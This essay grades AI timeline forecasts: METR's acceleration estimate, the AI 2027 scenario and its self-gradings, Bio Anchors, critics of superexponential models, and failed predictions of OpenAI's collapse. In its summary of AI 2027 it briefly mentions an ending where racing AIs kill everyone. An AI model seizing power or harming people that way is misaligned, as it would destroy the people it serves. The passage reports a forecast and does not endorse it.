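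Others doubted the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried about an explosion, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Critics have also questioned how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when its access depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It still criticised Anthropic's February and August risk reports, so simple deference is unlikely to explain its findings.

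Anthropic's incentives were mixed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its estimate, and investors might welcome evidence that it was speeding up. But the same evidence could bring tighter regulation, and it was awkward given the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, for the industry to slow down.

The estimate surprised people who might have been expected to favour it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even in the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts, made less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4%. The METR team's surprise makes it less likely that they simply found what they were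 looking for. But the result also needs confirmation, because an unexpected result from a single company is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one.

Public data can provide some of that confirmation. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Outsiders can check these records, but they omit whatever a company keeps secret. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as strong as its internal scores suggest, the ECI scores of its public models should also rise well above their old trend once it releases models that strong. A delayed release or a deliberate pause in training would make that test harder to interpret.

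## Scenarios and mathematical models of takeoff

A scenario is a dated story about how AI will develop, while a mathematical model calculates dates from assumptions about money, computing power and research. Both include early steps that readers can check before the predicted takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method that relies on these checks. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates their pace relative to the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates by the same factor. For example, if an event predicted to take six months takes eight, the pace is 75%, and an event predicted to take two years should take 32 months.

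### What 2026 Looks Like

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, his forecast of the next five years of AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He and his later co-authors list four of its successful predictions on the *AI 2027* website: that models would reason in written steps, that developers would spend more computing power on answering questions, that America would impose sweeping controls on chip exports, and that someone would spend $100 million on a training run.

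The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", with three exceptions. Two events happened earlier than Kokotajlo had expected. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The third exception was an expected rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen. Alexander wasn't a neutral reviewer, because he was helping to write the sequel by then, but readers can check the dates themselves.

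The 2021 scenario gave no probabilities, so it has no Brier score. It mostly extended existing trends in the size, cost and usefulness of models. Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* is more speculative because it extends trends for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. His success in 2021 is good evidence that he can extrapolate ordinary progress, but much weaker evidence that he can predict what happens once AI does the research.

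### Models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, and when a developer would be able to afford it. For the first estimate, Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses, some of which used comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. For the second, she projected "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

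In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander considers 2053 no longer plausible and 2043 rather late. Neither date has passed, so neither forecast has failed yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median of 2050 for AGI in June 2026. Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022.

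Some of the models' inputs have already proved wrong. John Crox compared them in 2025 with data from Epoch AI and found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and chip prices. But they had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. If the amount of computation grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year with 30% efficiency gains and 10.8-fold with 200% gains. A ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute would take about 15 years at the slower rate and a little under ten at the faster one.

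Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part. Her approach still held up better than her predicted date, since AI has improved largely through more computing power and more efficient use of it.

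### AI 2027

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his first scenario. He published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 with Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They wrote it one period at a time, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

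The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 and 2026 its AI agents improve from unreliable assistants into useful programmers. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and trains a model called Agent-1 with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. In 2027 coding agents substantially speed up this research. AI passes the human level around the middle of the year and becomes superintelligent by about the end of it. Meanwhile China steals the leading American model, and the American government comes to work with the AI companies much as it does with defence contractors. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and another in which they keep racing and the AIs eventually kill everyone.

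The year in the title was the authors' most likely single year, but their median dates, by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, were later. The story's dates had matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but by publication he had moved his median to 2028. Lifland's median for superhuman coding was 2030.

These positions are compatible, because a few early years can each be fairly likely while the remaining probability is spread over decades. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the other 43% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The authors made this distinction before things went slowly, since Alexander's announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but they only added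 a note about it to the scenario's front page in November 2025.

Writing a story step by step can also make its takeoff too fast. Suppose a takeoff needs four advances, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the more likely duration every time will write a 12-month story, which has a 13% chance of coming true. The most likely totals are 21 months, with one delay, and 30 months, with two, at about 35% each.

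### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027* on the quantities it could measure. It judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue run rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
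| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Faulty tests in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. The much smaller lead matters more to the scenario, in which one company gets well ahead of its American rivals.

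How well the forecast of time horizons has held up depends on which of the forecasters' curves is used. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. But it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the forecasters had shared, which contained an error. In a discussion on tdko's shortform, a page of brief posts, one of the forecasters apologised for showing a simplified curve and accepted that it was reasonable to judge them by it.

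The biggest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, this speedup was only 17% of the predicted amount. It argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, which reveal little directly about what AI can do in practice. The 17% figure is low mainly because the authors had lowered their starting estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. One of them replied to Second Thoughts that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario, which is evidence that customers find the systems useful.

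The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first and got a pace of between 58% and 66%. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. Dividing those numbers by the pace gives the new dates.

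| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category-based average | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | The authors' overall figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The averaging method alone therefore moves the predicted start of takeoff by almost a year. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. With that adjustment, their 65% figure implied a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

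All of these dates assume that the period of explosive progress will lengthen by the same factor as the period of ordinary progress. It might not, because a small delay in building AI that can do research would also delay everything that this AI was supposed to speed up. But the feedback could also be stronger than the authors expected.

### The second grading, and two outside checks

In August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and type of average used. Part of the improvement came from removing old predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing figures, so the poor SWE-bench result no longer counted. A pace of 75% implied full automation of coding in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied early 2028.

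The authors thought the early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate. They called the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made a heavy push for computing power. Some details in that chapter were better, such as its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind, when Epoch AI's index suggested about four. The largest numerical error was about public opinion, because Americans had been slower to see AI as a leading national problem than the scenario predicted.

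The authors graded themselves, which is a reason for caution. They estimated both the starting level and the result for the uplift figures. But in February they chose the less flattering average, and published a spreadsheet of the individual verdicts.

Outside checks have had broadly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late, though it noted that these were the easiest to verify. August was only four months after publication, so a one-month delay means that events moved at 80% of the predicted pace.

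A consultant in Hamburg with no ties to the authors has been tracking 53 predictions from the scenario. In 2026 he rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, for a combined success rate of 51%. He rated four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The success rate rises to 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded too, so it depends heavily on which predictions are counted. The tracker is also less independent than it looks, because he uses the authors' own grading as one of his reference points.

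He finds that several dangers have arrived before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. In the scenario, an AI is a formidable hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. A single estimate of how fast events are moving relative to the scenario hides differences like this one.

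The scenario also gives figures for the end of 2026, including a research uplift of 1.9 times and a leading company worth $2.5 trillion. In a typical run of the original model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by then. Mythos Preview's was about four hours, so the horizon would have to double almost five times in the rest of the year. METR's current tasks are too short to show whether that has happened. The authors guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would start in 2027.

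### Later, then earlier, then much earlier

The project's forecasts have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*, and the milestones they use have changed slightly. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

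| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

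The project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. News reports treated this as a retreat. Antena 3's Romanian account of a Guardian article was headlined *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Kokotajlo replied that the authors' forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a little later still. Their personal forecasts had changed less than the model's. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, whose median was December 2028, and had put his own date at 2030.

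Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change shortens ten doublings from 55 months to 40. He also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of only one year instead of three, which removes about one and a half doublings. New measurements supported the faster rate, but he lowered the threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and impressions like this can move a forecast a long way without any new data on the quantity it predicts.

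In August the team kept roughly the same dates but relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Its preferred method used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. If AI was speeding programmers up by only 4%, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, reaching an Automated Coder would take nearly four years.

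Kokotajlo was struck that he got much the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons. The agreement is less impressive because he chose the inputs for all three. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admitted that it might have been unconsciously biased.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months after the August update, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the part of this speedup caused by AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

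An acceleration of 1.7 times is ahead of the scenario because the scenario's uplift of 1.9 by the end of the year applies only to software research. The 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If software accounts for half of progress, speeding it up 1.9 times makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast. So the scenario now looked too cautious on the measure where it had looked worst in February.

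Even the fastest of the August forecasts, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave such an acceleration less than a 4% chance. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, which is close to the worst possible. Even with a good model, events given a 4% chance will happen about one time in 25. But a model that had given the same result a 20% chance should now get at least five times as much weight relative to this one as before.

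METR's figure could also be wrong. If the true value is at the low end of METR's range, it differs little from what the August model predicted, so people who had good reasons for their August forecast should move only part of the way towards the new estimate. Lifland and his colleagues treated their conclusions as depending on METR being right, but they named its report as the biggest reason for their new dates.

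The team looked for faults in its model and reached no firm conclusion. One of the main faults it suspected was that the model greatly underestimated how much coding AI helps when it falls just short of an Automated Coder. If so, research would speed up before companies reach that milestone. In December 2025 the team had made a closely related assumption less optimistic, which looked like a correction at the time but may have been a mistake.

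Another possibility is "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. In the model runs that match METR's estimate, AI already has about as much taste as a typical human researcher. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, noted in August that the team was not using research taste to predict its dates. He mentioned preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research questions with checkable answers.

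The team then tried several ways of producing a new date. In one, it kept the old model but discarded every run that didn't show an acceleration of 1.7 times in November. The remaining runs gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because it implied that AI's contribution had been growing more slowly. The weakness of this filtering is that it bases the forecast on a small set of extreme runs from a model that had just failed.

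Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent trend in research taste as a straight line, and another extrapolated from employees' reports of their own productivity. A third used Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI was doing. The methods share much of their evidence, most of it from a single company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

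Others accepted the direction of the change but thought it was too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argued that people who had to revise their forecasts so much in November should have believed what the companies had been telling them for months.

### The critics' case

Some critics reject the whole exercise. Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction", Antena 3 reports. A story with many specific events is almost certain to be wrong about some of them. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. Lifland acknowledged this problem to AXRP, saying that he and his co-authors had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs end up with, and that any specific guess would have been unlikely. They defend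 the detail on the grounds that a vague story can't be checked. That is fair, provided readers judge the pace and the main mechanism instead of tallying every detail.

In June 2025 titotal, the critic who later caught the Forecasting Research Institute's wording error, published a long and more technical critique of the timeline models behind the scenario. Lifland checked a draft for mistakes before publication and updated the model while titotal was still writing. The update dealt with some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still stood.

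Much of the dispute is about "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. The time for n doublings is then 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 40, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, however low it was at the start. Going from one hour to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 27 months. Starting from one minute takes about 17 doublings, or 33 months. A starting point 60 times lower therefore delays the result by only six months, whereas it would delay it by two years if every doubling took four months. A model like this depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what today's systems can do.

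Defenders of the assumption say that doublings should become easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. This is plausible but hard to test before AI can do projects that long. When one reader set the December 2025 model so that doublings became no easier, its forecast for the Automated Coder was 2042, about a decade later than Lifland's median. Another critic pointed out that METR's exponential trend had held up for almost a year while the original model's superexponential one had not. In August the team switched to coding uplift, which partly answers this criticism because, the team says, the result depends less on whether growth is superexponential.

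Critics have also questioned the time-horizon data itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR measured human completion times using a small, biased sample of its peers. On most of the tasks, a computer can score the answer, mistakes have minor consequences, and the work involves no other people. If real work is harder in ways these tasks leave out, a model based on them will give dates that are too early.

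FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines research, did not expect superhuman coding until the early 2030s. The authors published that forecast alongside their own. Lifland's judgement was closer to FutureSearch's than to the scenario's. In August 2026 he still thought his 2030 date had held up better than the model's, but he abandoned it in November. It is still unclear whether FutureSearch was too cautious, since a Superhuman AI Researcher had not arrived by 4 December 2026.

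The best recent evidence for the sceptics comes from data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. The technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam analysed the data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated that, at an 80% success rate, the systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. By his calculation, *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

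The scenario allowed for some gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, as Naam acknowledges, but probably not one this large. If the gap stayed the same, it would only delay the forecast by a little over two years, since a factor of 100 is about seven doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a much more serious problem, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied. His findings don't directly contradict METR's, however, because an AI that often fails on longer tasks can still speed up a researcher who supervises it, and because the two sets of data come from different companies.

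Naam also doubts that the feedback can sustain itself, though he has said he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. In September, before METR's report, he estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain the feedback. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view from data on research spending, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* They found that progress had accelerated but that each unit cost more than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from nearly useless to extremely capable in about three years by combining skill with persistence.

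### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, a condition it first stated openly in August 2026. Its earlier documents implied that the forecast dates allowed for regulation and other deliberate delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Anyone scoring those dates therefore has to guess which assumption each forecaster made.

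The condition makes sense for a model of technology, which can't predict what governments will do. But it also makes the forecast easier to confirm than to refute. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will have been right, whether or not anyone tried to slow progress. If it doesn't arrive, that will show the forecast was wrong only if there was no substantial slowdown.

The unscored cases could also distort the record in the other direction, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing alarmingly fast. If a forecaster correctly gives a 60% chance of a takeoff without intervention, a takeoff would be coming in 60 of 100 possible worlds. Governments might stop it in 30 of those and unnecessarily slow AI in four of the other 40. The forecast could then be scored in the remaining 66 worlds. A takeoff would happen in 30 of them, or 45%, so the forecaster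 would look overconfident despite being perfectly calibrated.

The forecasters are also trying to bring about a slowdown that would make their forecast impossible to score. In July 2026 the team published Plan A, a scenario running to 2040 in which America and China regulate AI jointly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a "wish list", not a prediction. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This is consistent with their beliefs, since people who expect a disaster should want to prevent it. But if they succeed, sceptics and forecasters will be able to disagree about whether the slowdown prevented a takeoff or none was ever coming.

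They could reduce the problem by defining a substantial slowdown in advance, such as by how much the leading companies would have to cut their training and for how long. They could also publish a second probability that accounts for possible slowdowns, which anyone could score at the end of 2027. Shorter-range forecasts also help. The August forecast of AI-attributable acceleration covered less than three months and gave the team a reason to doubt its model more than a year before the end of 2027.

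## Predictions that a leading AI company would collapse

Predictions of collapse should be easier to score than predictions of takeoff, because everyone would notice if a company as large as OpenAI went bankrupt or sold itself. By 4 December 2026 it had done neither, so every prediction that it would collapse by an earlier date was wrong. But few of the predictions had deadlines. Most were warnings that OpenAI would be in trouble if something else happened first, and people tend to forget that condition.

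### The first deadline and the 2024 funding round

In 2023, press articles said that OpenAI might be bankrupt by the end of 2024. It did not go bankrupt, and the costs quoted at the time gave little reason to expect that it would. Ed Zitron's newsletter article *How Does OpenAI Survive?* later cited an estimate from early 2023 that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $256 million a year. Microsoft had just agreed to invest $10 billion. It paid in stages, largely in credits for its own cloud service, but a tenth of the investment would have covered that running cost for almost four years. Training and staff cost extra, and ChatGPT's running costs rose as more people used it. Still, the biggest threat to OpenAI's independence in those two years was a boardroom dispute in November 2023 rather than a shortage of cash.

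Zitron's own prediction, from the summer of 2024, was more careful. He wrote that he was not saying OpenAI "will for sure collapse". He argued that to survive for more than two years it would have to manage its awkward dependence on Microsoft, keep raising more money than any start-up ever had, make its models vastly cheaper to build and run, find uses for them that no researcher had yet thought possible, and automate enough work through those uses to justify the investment.

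OpenAI was still in business when the two years ended in the summer of 2026. It had raised the money, but it almost certainly hadn't found uses that no researcher had imagined, since researchers had imagined nearly everything, including AI programmers, long before 2024. So the five things weren't all necessary for its survival, and the prediction failed as worded. Zitron also wrote that OpenAI could not last more than "a few more years" in "its current form". That prediction is much harder to score, because it has no exact date and OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm in 2025.

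In September 2024, OpenAI was trying to raise about $7 billion. Marcus wrote in *Five reasons why OpenAI’s $150B financing might fall apart* that it was "at least possible" the deal would fail, and that OpenAI might then run out of money before it could release its next products. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would make major concessions to close the deal. The deal closed in October, so his warning about running out of money never applied. His prediction about concessions was more accurate, since OpenAI promised to return the investors' money if it didn't restructure within two years, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*.

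In *OpenAI*, the business journalist Dana Blankenhorn (2024) wrote that the same deal had prevented an "imminent bankruptcy". He admitted that he had been wrong about the timing of OpenAI's collapse, but he still expected it and gave no new date. He also doubted that OpenAI would find the $11.6 billion of revenue it was planning for 2025. That doubt proved wrong, since OpenAI took in $13.07 billion that year, according to Zitron's later reporting.

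### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that OpenAI could not keep charging for its models when rivals gave similar ones away.

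Earlier critics had mostly said that OpenAI's costs were too high, whereas this argument was about the price it could charge. The worry was reasonable, but the commentators rarely gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score most of their predictions individually.

Investors were not put off for long. By the end of March 2025 OpenAI was finalising a $40 billion round that valued it at $300 billion, nearly twice its October valuation. It raised $8.3 billion of this in August, and Fortune (2025) relayed a report that investors had offered about five times as much. The sudden loss of revenue that people feared in January 2025 did not happen either. In March 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $29.4 billion in 2026, and by late 2026 it was forecasting $35 billion. Cheap rivals may still limit what it can charge. Zitron noted in 2026 that business customers were complaining about costs and that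 AI companies had recently cut prices.

### Predictions made in 2026

Bankers told the trade magazine IFR in January 2026 that OpenAI would be $20 billion short that year as bills from its suppliers came due. IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026) raised the question of whether the company might buckle. The bankers were pitching for OpenAI's business, so they stood to earn fees from any rescue. About a month later OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $110 billion, and by the end of March the total had reached $122 billion. The bankers may well have been right about the shortfall, but its size didn't show whether OpenAI could raise the money.

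In the same month, Mallaby predicted that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months. According to Futurism, he thought OpenAI would need "daunting sums" even if it broke many of its spending promises and paid for others with shares, and that the capital markets "seem unlikely to deliver". Investors provided such sums within three months. This weakens his reasoning more than his forecast, which could still come true.

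By 4 December, about ten and a half of Mallaby's 18 months had passed. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, a starting estimate of 50% should have fallen to about 29%. The fall should probably be smaller, because a company that has just raised $122 billion is unlikely to run out of money straight away, so most of the risk comes near the end of the period.

A more modest forecast, of a delay rather than a collapse, has done well, though a delay is easier to predict. OpenAI had been aiming to list its shares on a stock exchange in late 2026. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), a note the financial data company published in the spring, called this "unrealistic". Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Pressure as Its IPO Timeline Slips Further* (2026) reports that PitchBook's analysts thought mid-to-late 2027 more likely, because investors would want to see several more quarters of steady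 results. OpenAI has since moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027.

In August 2026, just after his two-year period ended, Zitron wrote that OpenAI would almost certainly have to raise more money by March 2027, probably about as much as in its last round. He thought OpenAI would either become the most successful company in history or run out of money "at some point". But OpenAI could also cut its spending and continue as a smaller company, or a larger firm could absorb it while it still had cash.

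| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Probability | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press articles, 2023 | OpenAI might go bankrupt | End of 2024 | None ("might") | Wrong |
| Zitron, summer 2024 | OpenAI cannot survive unless it does five things | Summer 2026 | None | Wrong as worded |
| Marcus, September 2024 | If the funding round fails, OpenAI could be in trouble | None | None ("at least possible") | Condition not met |
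| Blankenhorn, before October 2024 | Bankruptcy is imminent | None stated | None | Wrong, as he admits |
| Blankenhorn, October 2024 | Bankruptcy is still coming | None | None | Cannot be scored |
| Various commentators, January 2025 | Cheap models will ruin OpenAI's business | Mostly none | Mostly none | No ruin; mostly too vague to score |
| IFR, January 2026 | A $20 billion shortfall might make OpenAI buckle | End of 2026 | None | OpenAI raised far more than the shortfall |
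| Mallaby, January 2026 | OpenAI will run out of money | Mid-July 2027 | None | Open |
| PitchBook, spring 2026 | OpenAI will not list in late 2026 | End of 2026 | None ("unrealistic") | Almost certainly right |
| Zitron, August 2026 | OpenAI must raise another large round | March 2027 | None ("almost-certainly") | Open; a smaller round is partly complete |
| Zitron, August 2026 | OpenAI runs out of money unless it becomes the most successful company ever | None | None | Cannot be scored |

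None of these predictions has a numerical probability, so none has a Brier score. The ones with firm dates were mostly the ones that turned out wrong, but the undated ones gave investors and customers much less to act on.

### Cash runway

Most of these predictions rely on calculating a company's cash runway, which is the number of months until its money runs out if it raises no more. Runway equals the company's cash divided by its monthly burn, the money it pays out each month minus the money it takes in.

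Suppose an AI lab has $24 billion in the bank, spends $3 billion a month and takes in $1 billion. Its cash falls by $2 billion a month, so it would run out in a year. The table shows how quickly that date can change.

| Change | Cash | Monthly spending | Monthly revenue | Monthly burn | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24bn | $3bn | $1bn | $2bn | 12 months |
| Investors put in $12 billion | $36bn | $3bn | $1bn | $2bn | 18 months |
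| Revenue doubles | $24bn | $3bn | $2bn | $1bn | 24 months |
| Both | $36bn | $3bn | $2bn | $1bn | 36 months |
| Revenue and spending both double | $24bn | $6bn | $2bn | $4bn | 6 months |

One funding round adds six months to the runway, and an immediate doubling of revenue adds twelve. If revenue takes a year to double at a steady pace and then stops growing, the runway is 18 months. In the last row, the lab's revenue doubles, but it runs out of money twice as fast because it is spending heavily on growth. Zitron thinks this is roughly OpenAI's situation. According to his account of leaked figures, OpenAI spent $12.1 billion on training its models and serving customers in the first quarter of 2026, and earned $5.7 billion in revenue.

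An estimate of a lab's runway is most sensitive to errors in revenue or spending when the two are nearly equal. If a lab spends $10 billion a month and earns $9 billion, an analyst who underestimates its revenue by 10% will calculate a monthly burn of $1.9 billion instead of $1 billion, and so predict a runway about half as long as the real one.

It is also easy to confuse a company's loss with its cash burn. Paying staff partly in shares, for example, adds to the loss but uses no cash. Zitron gives OpenAI's loss for 2025 as $20.9 billion, whereas Futurism gives its cash burn as a little over $8 billion. Dividing OpenAI's cash by the loss instead of the burn would make its runway look less than half as long. Using the loss can also make a runway look too long, because a deposit on a data centre uses cash long before it appears as a loss.

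### Why the predicted dates were too early

Critics most often misjudged revenue growth and investors' willingness to pay. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, and it forecasts $35 billion for 2026. An analyst who assumed in early 2025 that sales would double each year, a generous assumption for almost any other company, would have expected less than $15 billion in 2026. The AI Digest survey showed that enthusiasts made the same mistake.

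OpenAI's own managers, by contrast, have been too optimistic. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reports that the company missed its internal targets for revenue and users in the first quarter of 2026. It signed its contracts for computing power with those higher expectations in mind, so its revenue can exceed every critic's forecast and still be too low to pay for that computing power.

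The critics made a larger error about investors. A runway calculation assumes no new funding, so it is useful for measuring how much a company depends on its investors. It is a forecast only if there is reason to think they will stop investing. Zitron's reason in 2024 was that nobody had ever raised as much as OpenAI would need. He estimated that it needed at least $5 billion a year, and noted that the largest funding round of the previous decade was the $14 billion that the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised in 2018. OpenAI then raised $41 billion in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026), and three times as much in the first quarter of 2026. The old record was a poor guide to how much investors would provide, because hardly any start-up had asked for more.

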